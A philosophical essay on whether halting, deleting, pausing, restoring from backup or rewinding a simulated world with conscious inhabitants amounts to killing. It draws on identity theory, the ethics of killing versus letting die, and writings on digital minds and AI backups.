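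The experiment has a weak point. To calculate Durham's last moment, including his memories of earlier ones, a computer would probably have to calculate the earlier ones first. The backward run would then replay moments that had already happened in the usual order.

Egan does not believe the theory in its pure form. In *The Dust Theory*, a page of answers he wrote almost thirteen years after the novel came out, he objects that the universe is more coherent than the theory requires. If every pattern occurs somewhere in the dust, then for each next moment in which Durham's chair stays where it is, there are countless others in which it dissolves into noise. The dust theory gives no reason to expect the orderly moment, but Müller's theory does, because that moment has a much shorter description. Müller's theory also doesn't need dust, since it treats self states as mathematical objects that exist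 whether or not any physical events match them.

In the forum discussion *getting over dust theory*, one contributor prefers to ignore minds made of dust because nobody can interact with them. That may be a sensible policy for everyone else, but it does not settle whether such a mind has experiences. An operator who has shut down the island will never hear from the islanders again, whether they have died or, as Müller would have it, are living out their 80 years.

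### Death in the bit model

If switching off the computer does not end Charlie's life, we should ask whether pneumonia ended Ana's. In the bit model, pneumonia did not end her life, but only because of how the model defines its probabilities.

Some programs make a computer print a string and then nothing more, so the probabilities of the string's two continuations add up to less than the probability of the string itself. Suppose, for illustration, that a string x has an algorithmic probability of 0.010, x followed by 0 has 0.001, and x followed by 1 has 0.003. The missing 0.006 means that in 60% of cases no further bit appears. Müller divides the probability of each continuation by the sum of the two, which raises the chance of a 0 from 10% to 25% and the chance of a 1 from 30% to 75%. This step, known as normalisation, gives every self state a successor. Without it, the missing 60% could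 naturally be read as the chance that the observer in state x dies. In *Law without law*, Müller says that under his postulates an observer never dies.

Charlie's survival is less impressive than it looked, because the model has no way to represent anyone's last moment. She would also survive a bullet, a plague or the death of her sun. Since the model contains neither external nor internal death, it cannot show that external death is less serious.

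In Müller's example of a death inside a world, Alice and Bob see a meteorite approaching. From Alice's point of view, there is a 99% chance that it will hit Bob. The future in which it hits him contains no further states of Bob, so Müller says that it is irrelevant to Bob's own experience and that something else will happen to him. Müller calls this subjective immortality, but he doubts it. In the bit model each state contains all the earlier ones, so nobody can forget anything, and he thinks that Bob's survival with his memories intact is probably an artefact of that assumption. He suspects that a meteorite strike would cause a massive loss of memory, after which Bob's path through the self states would start over. In 2025 he was still working on a version of the theory that allows people to forget.

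If that suspicion is right, the theory distinguishes between the two kinds of death, but in a surprising direction. When a technician stops a closed simulation, Ana still has a next moment under the laws of her world, and she finishes her sentence among the same neighbours. When she dies of pneumonia, she has no next moment under those laws, so she drops out of her world and loses her memories. Many philosophers hold that a person lasts only as long as some of her memories and character do, and they would say that Ana had died, whatever her self state became afterwards. Internal death would then end lives, and shutting down a closed simulation would not.

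Leaving out the normalisation, which Müller does not propose, would support the same conclusion. Ana's self state records that her lungs are failing, so the programs that explain it best will soon have no more of her states to print, and her chance of having no next moment is high. A shutdown is like the 0 that follows a long run of 1s. A program that runs the island for 500 years and then stops has to contain the number 500, which makes it longer than a program that runs the island for ever, so an islander's chance of a sudden end is low. But this shows only that nobody could predict the shutdown from the islanders' memories. On the ordinary view, people often die of things that nobody could have predicted from their memories. The asymmetry between Ana's death and a shutdown arises only because Müller treats what induction predicts as what happens.

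Müller says that whether a shutdown ends anyone's life depends on how much information has entered the simulation from outside. If an operator has been talking to Ana for years, the shortest explanation of her self state includes his world and his computer. Switching off the computer is then an event in the world that explains her, just as the meteorite is in Bob's. For the inhabitants of an open simulation, an external death may therefore be no different from an internal one.

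### Who is supposed to survive

If we say that Charlie and Ana carry on, we assume that someone moves from one self state to the next. In their debate, McQueen argues that Müller cannot explain who that is. Either selves are fundamental and exist in addition to the self states, or they somehow emerge from the states, and McQueen thinks neither option works.

If selves are fundamental, each one is like a soul that jumps from pattern to pattern. Suppose you are talking to a relative who, by bad luck, jumps to some very improbable state. You would still see her sitting across the table, but it is unclear who you would be talking to. McQueen also borrows a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which surgeons divide a patient's brain and put each half in a new body. Under Müller's law, the patient would have about a one-half chance of becoming each of the two people who wake up. If one soul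 jumps into one of them, the other is presumably empty, and nobody could find out which. Every soul could even jump into the same state at once.

If selves emerge from the states, something has to tie certain states together into one life. Parfit held a view of this kind, and McQueen thinks that on his view the tie requires continuity in space and time, which self states lack because they are not in space or time. Psychological similarity can't provide the tie, because your present state is followed equally well by a self state in which you read the next sentence, one in which you go back to the first, and one in which you throw the page away. Defining a self as a chain of highly probable transitions would make it impossible for anything improbable to happen to anyone, and the patient with the divided brain would have no single most probable successor. McQueen concludes that nobody has said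 what the probabilities are probabilities of.

Müller replies that his theory has no fundamental selves and doesn't need them. He imagines that Alice and all her copies are duplicated n times in a row, until 2^n people remember being her. All of them are conscious. Before the first duplication, the theory gives Alice a chance of ending up as each of them, and she should rationally base her expectations on these chances. He adds that physicists have never agreed on what the probabilities in quantum mechanics mean either, yet they still make excellent predictions.

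The comparison with quantum mechanics is of limited help because physicists can repeat a quantum experiment thousands of times and count the results, but nobody can count how often people wake up after a shutdown. Müller concedes this in the same paper, and agrees with McQueen that the meaning of his probabilities needs more work. The gap matters because Joan's operator wants to know whether she survived. Telling him that her last self state had probable successors answers his question only if a successor's experiences count as Joan's.

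In a version of *Algorithmic Idealism I* revised in August 2026, Sienicki (2024) says that two identical patterns need not be the same person, and that Müller's strongest theorems hold only for the bit model. He also warns against drawing moral conclusions from the theory, because a law about which self states are likely to come next does not specify whose welfare counts or who is responsible for what. Ending a simulation is not automatically harmless just because the theory leaves some first-person continuation possible. Anyone who thinks it harmless needs further premises about consciousness, welfare, identity and moral status.

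The bit model shows why he is right. Bob survives the meteorite in that model, and Bob would survive a murderer in the same way. If such survival made a shutdown innocent, it would make murder innocent too. Someone who accepts the theory and still condemns murder must think that killers do wrong even though their victims' experiences continue, perhaps because killers separate them from everyone they know. That person would then have to show that an operator who shuts down a simulation does not commit the same wrong. If the simulation is closed, they could reply that the inhabitants keep their world and one another, but that reply requires all of Müller's theory to be true, including the parts he has not finished.

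An operator considering shutting down the island cannot wait for him to finish. Even if the operator were 90% confident that the islanders would live on after the shutdown, he would be taking a 10% chance of ending 8,000 lives, which is as bad in expectation as ending 800 for certain. And 90% is far too high for a theory that nobody can test from outside and whose only worked-out version implies that nobody can die. The operator should assume that stopping the machine for good would kill the islanders.

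## Pauses, saved copies and rewinds

If a simulated person depends on the running computation, she dies when it stops for good. But when the computer stops, even the operator may not know whether it has stopped for good. He might restart it after the weekend, save its last state and forget about it, or erase everything, and the simulated person would notice no difference when it stopped.

### From a pause to a deletion

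The shortest stops can't be deaths, because a computer works in steps and nothing happens in the simulated world between them. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) ask whether the law could require an off-switch in AI systems that had legal rights, and describe using one as a longer-than-usual pause. Suppose the island's operator stops the computer on Friday evening and resumes from the same state on Monday morning. An islander who was halfway through a sentence finishes it, and everybody still lives for 80 years.

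Surgeons do something similar when they repair certain aneurysms. They cool the patient until the heart stops and the brain shows no electrical activity, then warm the patient up again afterwards. Hayworth points out in *Killed by bad philosophy* (2010) that we do not regard such patients as having died.

Pausing one person is worse for her than pausing her whole world. If the operator suspended a 30-year-old islander for 20 of the island's years, she would wake to find her husband 20 years older and her parents dead or close to death. Alexander and Simon classify a suspension that keeps the person's full state as a restriction of liberty, like quarantine, and not as a violation of a right to go on existing. Suspension is milder than prison in one respect, because a prisoner lives through the sentence and loses those years of life.

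Suppose the operator saves the island on a disk, intends to restart it, and dies. The disk decays in a cupboard and ends up in a landfill. In an online debate about halted simulations, one participant compared such cases to a method of execution in Dan Simmons's *Hyperion* novels. The executioners seal a convict in a small, comfortable suite of rooms with a device that will kill him at some random time. Sealing him in creates a potential harm, which a rescue would remove and the device makes actual. Likewise, halting a simulation creates a potential harm, restarting it removes that harm, and destroying the record makes it actual.

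The comparison is imperfect because the convict goes on living in his box, whereas the saved islanders experience nothing. Several contributors to another online discussion, *an ethical puzzle about brain emulation*, argue that whatever matters about a mind happens while a computer calculates its states, and that copying the results to a disk adds nothing. If they are right, and nobody restarts the island, its inhabitants had their last experience on the day of the halt. Later events only determine that it was the last, just as a man who leaves home on Monday has left for the last time only if he never comes back.

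A saved state benefits the people in it only by giving them a chance of going on. Saving the island's state and stopping it with no chance of a restart is therefore as bad for the islanders as deleting it. Alexander and Simon's classification seems too mild for this case, although they have in mind a switch whose use somebody reviews periodically. If the chance of a restart is one in ten, halting the island is as bad in expectation as 7,200 deaths.

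Deletion has degrees as well. Suppose the operator encrypts the saved island and loses the key. If the key is much shorter than the record, only one key will turn the scrambled data back into people, and somebody who tried every key would eventually recover them. A 256-bit key could take up to about 10^77 attempts. If the key is random and as long as the record, the scrambled data fit every possible island equally well, so the islanders are gone. A contributor to *an ethical puzzle about brain emulation* concludes that losing a key deletes a mind to the extent that the key is hard to recover.

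### What an internal death destroys

An operator who saves the island's state before shutting it down keeps a record of every islander exactly as she was. When Ana dies of pneumonia inside the simulation, her brain cells die and the connections between them break down, so a copy saved a day later records only her corpse. Advocates of freezing the dead use the term "information-theoretic death" for the point at which nobody could reconstruct a mind from what remains of the brain. By that standard Ana is dead, but the islanders saved before the shutdown are not. Her death is therefore more final than theirs, unless the operator also has a record from before she died.

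Keeping such records would take a lot of storage. *An ethical puzzle about brain emulation* estimates that a brain has 120 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, so recording one brain at a single moment would take 120 terabytes at one byte per synapse. One contributor doubts that a byte is enough. At one byte per synapse, a record of all 8,000 islanders would take 960 petabytes, not counting their bodies or the island. An operator with enough storage to make one every hour could restore any islander with the loss of at most about 15 days of that islander's life.

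Another method needs less storage, but it works only if the simulation receives no outside input and its program uses no randomness. The same starting conditions then always produce the same history, so anyone who has kept them can calculate Ana again at any age. But recalculating a history may mean that everyone in it lives through it again. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, hold that running the same program twice produces twice as much experience. On that view, to recover an islander who died at the end of the island's 500th year, the operator would have to put the islanders through 50,000 deaths again. He could also use this method to recover a whole island that he had deleted. A death is therefore final when no usable record remains, whether its cause was inside or outside the simulation.

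Even a perfect record cannot undo everything that is bad about a death. Sandberg's *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) surveys the moral problems of copying the workings of particular brains into software. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he says that death is usually bad for several connected reasons. It may involve suffering, and it always stops experience and identity irreversibly. A brain emulation, though, could have a "partial death", in which it risks its life, is destroyed, and comes back from a backup without the memories it had formed since the backup was made.

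If the operator restores Ana from a record made the week before she fell ill, her life resumes, but her fever and fear still happened. *An ethical puzzle about brain emulation* begins with kidnappers who torture a man and then return him to exactly his earlier physical and mental state. They have plainly wronged him, though he has no injuries and no memory of the torture. In Sandberg's terms, Ana has suffered without an irreversible loss. If the operator painlessly deletes an islander and every record of her, she irreversibly loses everything without suffering.

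### Whether the restored person is the same person

So far we have assumed that the woman whom the operator restores is Ana. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) examines a similar assumption in *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*. He imagines a neighbour called Shriya, a conscious AI with a robot body and a humanlike mind, who backs herself up once a year. She dies in a parachuting accident in August, and a week later a new Shriya arrives, restored from her March backup. It feels to her as if she fell asleep in March and woke in August. She has lost the months in between and will have to retake her knitting course. If the last backup were ten years old, she would have lost much more, and if it dated from when she was five, the accident would be much more like an ordinary death. Schwitzgebel asks whether death is then a matter of degree.

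Parfit's account of personal identity in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) supports the answer that it is. He holds that survival matters because of psychological continuity, the overlapping memories, intentions and character traits that link a person to her later self. He thinks these links can be stronger or weaker and can have any cause, so a computer file can preserve them. The links between the Shriya who jumped and the Shriya who arrived are strong, though five months are missing. If the backup had been made when she was five, hardly any links would remain.

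One of Schwitzgebel's cases makes this harder to accept. Suppose technicians had put the March backup into a second body straight away, and the two Shriyas had lived apart until one of them jumped. It would be little comfort to her that a woman elsewhere had been exactly like her in March. The original story differs only in that the second body starts up later. Schwitzgebel uses the case to ask whether the restored Shriya should go to prison for a crime the first one committed in July, but it raises the same doubt about whether the first one survived.

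Parfit would accept the parallel and say that neither death is as bad as it seems. He compares such a death to taking a sleeping pill that erases the memory of the last half hour before sleep. No later self will remember the minutes between taking the pill and falling asleep, yet hardly anyone would fear them as the end of a life. On his view, losing five months is worse than losing half an hour but is the same kind of loss. A critic will reply that the person who took the pill keeps the same body and brain overnight.

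Philosophers who think that a person is her body, or at least her brain, have to decide what a simulated person's body is. If it is the hardware, she might die whenever the computer moves her from one chip to another. Alexander and Simon avoid this problem by relying only on the claim that a pause on the same machine does not kill the person. If the person's body is the simulated one, it lasts through a pause along with everything else in her world. But if the operator restores Ana after her funeral, her old body is still in the ground, and the restored woman seems to be a duplicate.

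For today's AI systems, it is unclear even which thing would have to survive. *How to Count AIs* (2026) notes that what counts as shutting down an AI agent depends on whether the agent is the model, one running instance of it or a single conversation. A simulated person raises fewer such difficulties because they have one brain and one body.

On the least hopeful view, a restored person is always somebody new. Khadangi (2026) defends a version of this view in *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind*, proposing that a conscious subject is a continuing physical process that has to live with the consequences of its own choices. Such a process can survive a pause if an unbroken physical chain carries its state. But if the chain breaks and someone rebuilds the process from a detached record, the result is a successor with a copy of the old memories. Restoring a checkpoint, a saved state of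 an AI system, could therefore end one life and begin another.

Khadangi also ran an experiment on four language models, without claiming that they are conscious. In 12 trials, he saved a model's working state, terminated its process, and continued from the saved state in a new process. The outputs and internal states exactly matched those of an uninterrupted run. He takes this as evidence that computation can stay the same while the physical lineage breaks. However, the break follows from his definition of a lineage, not from anything he measured. A state written to a disk and read back also travels along a physical chain, and it is hard to see why a person could survive the weekend in memory chips but not on a disk.

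His moral warning is more persuasive than the theory behind it. A developer might repeatedly create conscious processes, train them by making them suffer, end them, and restore them from checkpoints. Every restored copy might sincerely report a pleasant, uninterrupted life. But the suffering would still have happened, and it would matter even if Parfit were right and the copies were the same people.

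### Whether a backup makes killing less serious

In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2013) approaches killing without settling any of these questions about identity. He opposes the irreversible destruction of knowledge, thoughts and perspectives, except perhaps by their owner, and considers it worse the more valuable they are, the longer they took to create and the harder they are to replace. He thinks this explains what is wrong with murder and with burning the Library of Alexandria. In his view, deleting the last copy of an emulated brain should count as murder, but deleting one of several copies seems at worst like property damage, because somebody can restore it.

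Aaronson thinks it is an open scientific question whether anyone could copy a human brain in this way. He explores the conjecture that nobody could, though he is sceptical of it. Quantum mechanics forbids exactly copying an unknown quantum state, and tiny quantum details might affect what a brain does. If they do, killing a human being always destroys something irreplaceable, and humans differ morally from emulations for a reason unrelated to being made of flesh. He later suggested similarly, in *My podcast with Dan Faggella*, that human minds may be special because nobody can clone, predict or rewind them.

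By Aaronson's measure, shutting down the island destroys nothing if its state is saved, while Ana's pneumonia destroys something unique. Deleting the island and all its records would amount to 8,000 murders and the loss of a civilisation. But Aaronson gives an odd reason why murder is wrong, which is that deleting the last copy of someone deprives the rest of society of a unique store of knowledge and experience. If the operator deletes everyone on a closed island that nobody outside has ever looked at, the society outside loses nothing it was using, and no society remains inside to lose anything. The islanders themselves seem to have a stronger complaint than either society.

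Suppose also that, without your knowledge, somebody made a perfect copy of your brain last night and locked it in a safe. A man who shoots you this morning has done more than damage property. If nobody ever opens the safe, you are no better off than any other victim. A copy helps you only if somebody will use it. On views that deny that a copy is you, it doesn't help you even then. Khadangi makes the related point that the mere existence of an unused backup has no bearing on whether a process is a subject.

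In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) argue that anyone who gives one kind of being less moral consideration than another must point to a relevant difference between them. Alexander and Simon report that Schwitzgebel does not accept being easy to duplicate as such a difference. But he thinks backups can affect what we should do. If firefighters can rescue either two ordinary humans or Shriya and her companion, whose backups are seven months old, he thinks they should probably rescue the humans. He worries that a general rule of this kind would give humans a permanent privilege.

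These judgements can be reconciled if a backup reduces what its owner stands to lose but not her moral status. A thief who takes a hundred pounds does less harm to a rich man than to a poor one, but both have the same right to their money. This view also explains why, as Schwitzgebel says, someone who secretly deletes Shriya's backup wrongs her even if she never needs it. He has put her at risk of losing much more in her next accident.

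### Rewinding the island

A rewind restores a whole world from an earlier saved state and discards what has happened since. Suppose the operator rewinds the island by ten simulated years. The population is still 8,000, but the 1,000 people who died during the decade are back, aged between 70 and 79, and the 1,000 children born during it are gone. The other 7,000 people are ten years younger and remember nothing of those years.

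The rewind affects the 7,000 unequally. A woman of 79 becomes 69 and has 11 years ahead of her instead of one. A boy of 12 becomes a two-year-old and loses nearly everything that made him the boy he was. Altogether, 500 islanders aged 10 to 14 return as children under five. If Parfit is right about what matters in survival, the rewind is close to death for them.

What happens to everyone else also depends on the view of identity.

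| View | The 1,000 who had died | The 1,000 born since | The other 7,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity | Return without their last years | Die | Lose ten years, and the youngest come close to dying |
| Bodily continuity | Return only if a restored simulated body is the same body | Die | Survive on the same condition |
| A restored person is someone new | Stay dead, and replicas take their place | Die | Die, and replicas take their place |

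The children die on every view. They were alive, the operator deleted them from outside, and the earlier saved state contains no trace of them. A rewind that undoes 1,000 deaths inside the simulation therefore also kills 1,000 people from outside it. If a restored person is always someone new, the rewind kills 8,000 people and does not bring back any of the dead.

The children might survive the rewind if the simulation is closed and leaves nothing to chance. The same decade would then happen again, and after ten outside days the island would be in exactly the state that the operator discarded, with the same children on it. If a recalculated person is the same person, the rewind would be like a ten-day pause for them. But the 1,000 old people would have died again on the same days, having gained at most a repeat of years they had already lived. To give them longer lives, the operator would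 have to change something, such as the age at which islanders die. That change would spread through the island and affect when, or whether, couples conceive, so different children would probably be born instead of the original ones.

A rewind need not kill anyone if everyone in the simulation is already dead. Suppose the simulated volcano has killed all 8,000 islanders, and the operator goes back to the previous week and removes the volcano. Any baby born during that week stays dead, but the volcano killed it, not the rewind. If a restored person can be the same person as the one who died, everyone else is alive again, with no memory of that week.

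The operator can bring back the dead without discarding anyone now living. With a second computer, he could run the restored island alongside the present one. If he had only one, he could save the present island before rewinding. The children would then be in the same position as anyone else whose world has been saved and stopped, and whether he had killed them would depend on whether anyone ever ran their island again.

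## Whether shutting down is killing or withdrawing support

An operator who shuts the island down for good and keeps no record of it seems to kill the islanders, whereas one who leaves it running only lets them die of ageing. This is an obvious moral difference, because most people think killing is harder to justify than letting die.

This argument does not cover every case. An operator who leaves a simulated person on a failing chip only allows her death, while one who starts a plague inside the simulation kills through that world's own biology. But the argument does cover the usual cases, a deliberate shutdown and an illness that nobody outside arranged. It holds only if killing differs morally from letting die and switching off the machine is killing.

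### Doing and allowing

In *Killing and Letting Die*, Foot argues that killing someone is morally different from letting them die. In her view, a person is the agent of a death if she starts the fatal sequence of events, or keeps it going when it would otherwise have stopped. If she only lets the sequence run its course, she is not the agent, even if she could have stopped it. The technician who erased Ana was therefore the agent of her death, but an operator who watched her die of pneumonia was not.

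Foot relies on a pair of cases much like Woollard's mountain rescue. Rescuers hurrying to save five people from a rising tide may drive past one other person in danger, but they may not drive over one person trapped on the road.

She explains the difference by distinguishing two kinds of right. People have rights against interference, and sometimes have rights to goods or services, such as help someone has promised them. Interfering with someone usually takes more justification than withholding help, so saving five people justifies not helping one man but doesn't justify crushing him.

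This also gives Foot an answer to Rachels's example of Jones, who watched his cousin drown in the bath. Jones had a duty to help the child and no good reason not to, so he may have behaved as badly as Smith, who drowned his own cousin. An operator who could easily cure Ana but lets her die out of spite is no better than Jones. The distinction can excuse an operator only if he has a good reason not to step in.

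According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Warren Quinn argues that rights against interference are the stronger ones because a person's body would not really be his own if others could destroy it whenever they stood to gain more than he would lose. Frances Howard-Snyder replies that Quinn has not shown what makes these rights specially worth respecting. Quinn's argument is also difficult to apply to simulated persons. Ana's body is a pattern in memory chips that belong to the operator, so the argument protects her only if her body can still be her own.

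Consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, deny that the distinction between killing and letting die matters in itself. Rachels (1979), in *Killing and Starving to Death*, defends the Equivalence Thesis, which holds that letting someone die is just as bad as killing. He admits that the thesis is radical and that some common moral intuitions must be wrong if it is true. In *Rich and Poor*, Peter Singer extends this conclusion from euthanasia to deaths from hunger and infection. Jeff McMahan also doubts the distinction, in a passage reproduced on the quotation page *doing and allowing*. If someone must choose between killing one person and letting two die, he finds it hard to believe that how she acts on that one occasion could matter more than a whole human life. A defender of the distinction could reply that the one person also has a whole life to lose, and that the reason not to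 kill him is his claim against being killed, not the importance of the killer's conduct.

The Equivalence Thesis makes leaving people to die on the island look worse, without making it any more acceptable to shut the island down. If an operator could cure a dying islander by pressing a key, refusing to cure her would be as bad as deleting her, provided his motives and the burden on him were the same either way.

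### A machine that must keep running

The other claim, that switching off the machine is killing, is less certain than it seems. A simulated person needs electricity and working chips throughout her life. The operator supplies both, so an operator who stops the machine may be withdrawing support rather than killing her.

Doctors face a similar question about life support. In *Two Ways to Kill a Patient*, Bronner (2018) defends the "Standard View" that a doctor who withdraws life-sustaining treatment allows the patient to die but does not kill him. Britain's Law Lords took this view in 1993 when they authorised doctors to remove the feeding tube of Tony Bland, who was in a persistent vegetative state.

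It should not matter whether the operator shuts the computer down by pressing a key or by failing to press one. Foot observes that a respirator that had to be turned on every morning would raise the same moral problems as an ordinary one. Suppose the island's computer halts at midnight unless the operator presses a key, so that he can end 8,000 lives by doing nothing. If his inaction excused him, any operator could turn a future killing into a letting die by installing a timer.

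Some accounts of the distinction do treat the timer as important. For Jonathan Bennett, someone does harm, roughly, if most of the ways he could have behaved at the time would have avoided it. By that test, an operator who shuts down an ordinary machine at midnight does harm, because almost anything else he could have done would have left it running. If he lets a machine with a timer stop, he only allows the harm, because almost anything he could have done would have had the same result. But Bennett also thinks the distinction has no moral weight in itself.

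### Three people at the switch

In *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* (1993), McMahan looks for factual criteria for sorting such cases. One is whether the person who removes the support also provided it. Suppose a man jumps from a burning building and a firefighter places a net beneath him. If the man's enemy takes the net away, the enemy kills him.

McMahan also asks whether the support is already operative. If the firefighter moves her own net to catch five other people before the man has landed in it, she only lets him die. McMahan's remaining criterion is whether the support is self-sustaining or requires more from its provider. A life-support machine that needs no further action is still not self-sustaining if it keeps using the provider's resources. On this account, removing support is letting die when whoever removes it also provided it, and it is either not self-sustaining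 or not yet operative.

Three people could each end the island. The operator, who owns the computer and pays for its electricity, could switch it off. A stranger could break in and pull out the plug. The director of a foundation that has covered the operator's costs with a yearly grant could decline to renew it, and the machine would stop when the money ran out.

| | Operator who pays | Stranger who pulls the plug | Funder who declines to renew |
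|---|---|---|---|
| Provided the support? | Yes | No | Yes, until now |
| Self-sustaining? | No, it uses his money and machine | No | No, it needs another grant |
| Already operative? | Yes | Yes | Not next year's support |
| Result on McMahan's tests | Lets the islanders die | Kills them | Lets them die |

The operator and the stranger may make the same movement, but only the stranger kills the islanders. If the operator had asked him to pull out the plug, the stranger would have acted on the operator's behalf and, like the operator, would have let the islanders die rather than killed them.

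The funder has the best case for saying that he only let them die. In one of McMahan's examples, an accountant misunderstands his instructions and is about to give a tenth of a client's income to save people in a poor village. The client telephones to stop him, and so lets the villagers die. If the funder had promised another grant, the operator might have a right to the money, and the funder would also be breaking his promise. If he secretly took back money he had already handed over, he would be more like the enemy who removes the net.

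An operator can also lose the excuse that he is withdrawing his own support. Suppose he gives the computer, solar panels and a repair fund to an independent trust. If he returns a year later and switches the computer off, he kills the islanders, because they no longer depend on anything of his.

*McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid* (2005) objects that these tests depend on a moral judgement from the start. If resources properly belong to someone, he may rightly use or withhold them, so McMahan may be classing the withdrawal as letting die because he already thinks it permissible. McMahan's account also implies that a man who takes fish out of the sea kills them, but that if he takes fish he has bred out of his own aquarium, he lets them die. If one sea fish had slipped into the aquarium and he removed them all, he would kill that one and let the rest die.

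The article proposes asking what would have happened if the person had made no decision. If the operator had been unconscious, the island would have carried on, so he causes the deaths by switching it off. If the funder had been unconscious, he would have sent no money, so he lets the islanders die. This test groups the operator with the stranger, whoever owns the machine. But *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid* also denies that killing is harder to justify than letting die. By this test, a mother who does not feed her baby lets it die, but she still acts wrongly.

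Another problem for McMahan is the case of a man standing on a gallows with a noose around his neck. Somebody opens the trapdoor beneath him and he dies. This is plainly killing, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that McMahan may have to call it letting die if the trapdoor belongs to the person who opens it. Samuel Rickless thinks that removing a barrier is normally a way of allowing harm, but he makes an exception here because nothing was threatening the man until somebody opened the trapdoor. The islanders seem to be in the man's position. A patient on a ventilator has an illness that the ventilator holds off, whereas Ana was healthy when the technician stopped the machine.

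The choice of comparison also matters for Joan, whose computing capacity the operator could use to save five others. If deleting her withdraws support, the operator is like a doctor who takes one patient off a respirator so that five can use it, which seems to be letting die. If deleting her is like opening the trapdoor, the operator is like a surgeon who cuts up one patient for organs. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland take a middle position on removing a barrier to harm. They think people must sacrifice more to avoid removing such a barrier than to prevent a harm they had no part in, but less than to avoid doing harm directly.

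### The violinist and the child

Switching off the machine might be killing without being unjust. Thomson (1971), in *A Defense of Abortion*, imagines that you wake up in hospital connected to a famous violinist with a fatal kidney disease. His admirers have kidnapped you because only you have a matching blood type, and he will die unless he shares your kidneys for nine months. Thomson says you would kill him by disconnecting yourself, but you may do it because his right to life is a right not to be killed unjustly and does not include a right to your kidneys. An operator could say the islanders have a right to life but no right to his computer.

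Much depends on the size of the burden. If the violinist needed your kidneys for only an hour, at no risk to you, Thomson thinks refusing would be indecent, though still not unjust. A computer in the basement is a much smaller intrusion than a man attached to your back. A whole life on the island takes 80 days in the outside world, so less than three months of electricity would let every living islander reach 80. But to shut down the computer then without killing anyone, the operator would have to prevent further births, and the last 100 islanders would grow old with nobody younger to look after them.

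The violinist also needed help before he had anything to do with you, whereas the islanders need electricity because the operator made people who cannot live without it. Thomson considers a similar argument about a woman who becomes pregnant voluntarily, and leaves open whether the unborn person then has a right to use her body. She is firmer about parents who take a newborn home when they could have given it up for adoption. She says they have accepted responsibility for the child and may not withdraw support at the cost of its life just because they now find it difficult to provide.

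An operator who deliberately creates conscious people and runs their world for years looks more like these parents than like the kidnapped patient. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza also compare a creator's obligations to a parent's, and think a creator would probably owe more than we owe to strangers. An exception in McMahan's original rule supports this reply. Withdrawing aid does not count as letting die if the person who withdraws it caused the need for it.

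McMahan later gave up the exception. If a man infects someone, connects the victim to life support and then disconnects him, McMahan says that the disconnection only lets the victim die, but that it may turn the earlier infection into a killing. This is hard to apply to the island. The infection harms a healthy person, whereas the operator's earlier act started the islanders' world, and it would be strange to say that he killed them by starting it.

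The comparison with parents is weaker if the operator creates people by accident. Thomson imagines seeds that drift through the air and grow into people if they take root in a carpet. A householder who has fitted good window screens does not owe the use of her house to a seed that gets through a faulty one. A games company whose program unexpectedly produced conscious people, despite careful precautions, could similarly argue that it does not owe them the use of its computers. But if the company discovered them and kept the program running for ten years, it would begin to resemble the parents who took their baby home.

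Parents also expect their children to become independent, and nobody expects them to support all their descendants. The islanders have 100 children every outside day, so the operator's responsibility might never end. He cannot easily pass it to the children's parents, because no islander can pay the electricity bill.

Suppose the operator dies and his niece inherits the computer with the island running on it. She did not create anybody and has made no promises. On Thomson's view, she has no special responsibility for the islanders unless she accepts it, perhaps by paying for their electricity for a few years. She may refuse if supporting them would require a large sacrifice, though refusing would be callous if the sacrifice were small. McMahan's tests are harder to apply, because her uncle provided the support until now, but it now uses her money and her machine.

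Foot has a different objection to Thomson, which applies to the niece as much as to her uncle. The violinist's illness already threatens him, so someone who disconnects him allows the illness to take its course. Foot argues that a fetus is not in jeopardy and only depends on its mother as children depend on their parents for food. She concludes that abortion starts a fatal sequence. Thomson's defenders may reject that conclusion because they think a woman's claim to her own body is stronger than Foot allows, but the niece's claim to a computer is much weaker.

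If Foot is right about dependence, whoever switches off the machine starts the sequence that kills the islanders, whether or not she built it. Suppose the niece has also inherited a space station with a healthy astronaut aboard. If she switched off the air supply, few people would accept that she had merely stopped helping the astronaut to breathe. If she instead declined to send the next shipment of oxygen, people would be more willing to say that she let the astronaut die, though they might still blame her.

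The niece therefore has a weaker duty than her uncle to provide for the islanders indefinitely, but she has much the same duty not to switch them off. If she cannot afford to keep the island running, she could save its state, stop the machine and look for someone who can. The islanders would lose nothing if she succeeded.

### Banks's Simming Problem

On another view, ending an inhabited simulation is mass killing, and who supplies the electricity hardly matters. The novelist Iain M. Banks presents this view in *The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012), in a digression on what he calls the Simming Problem. *Dan Nexon on The Hydrogen Sonata* compares the simulation technology to the models social scientists use today, except that it can simulate whole societies.

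In the novel, civilisations test important decisions by simulating the consequences. Equations are usually enough, but some predictions require simulating people in such detail that they hope and suffer like anyone else. Most people in the novel think these individuals have the same rights as people outside, starting with the right to life, so switching them off when the experiment ends would be genocide. Most civilisations either avoid creating such people or intend from the start to run their world indefinitely. A small minority create and discard whole worlds, sometimes for fun, and other civilisations shun them for it.

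Some of Banks's characters think that an instant shutdown is harmless if nobody sees it coming. They reason that the simulated people did not exist before, served a purpose, and have gone back to not existing. By the same reasoning, parents who had a child to get help on the farm could painlessly kill her in her sleep after the harvest.

The forum post *Nonperson Predicates* describes how the same kind of killing could happen unintentionally. An AI tries to understand people by building and testing models of them. If the models are detailed enough to be people, each one dies when the AI rejects the hypothesis it represents, and there could be trillions of them. The post argues that anyone who would hesitate to kill a million people with a nuclear weapon should hesitate here too.

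*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) considers a fictional company that makes a digital person called Emma by creating and deleting many earlier versions of her. The paper argues that destroying a person seriously wrongs that person unless it has a special justification, such as self-defence. The company cannot claim self-defence, because many of the versions it deleted were too poorly developed to threaten anyone. An operator would find it even harder to argue that the islanders threatened him.

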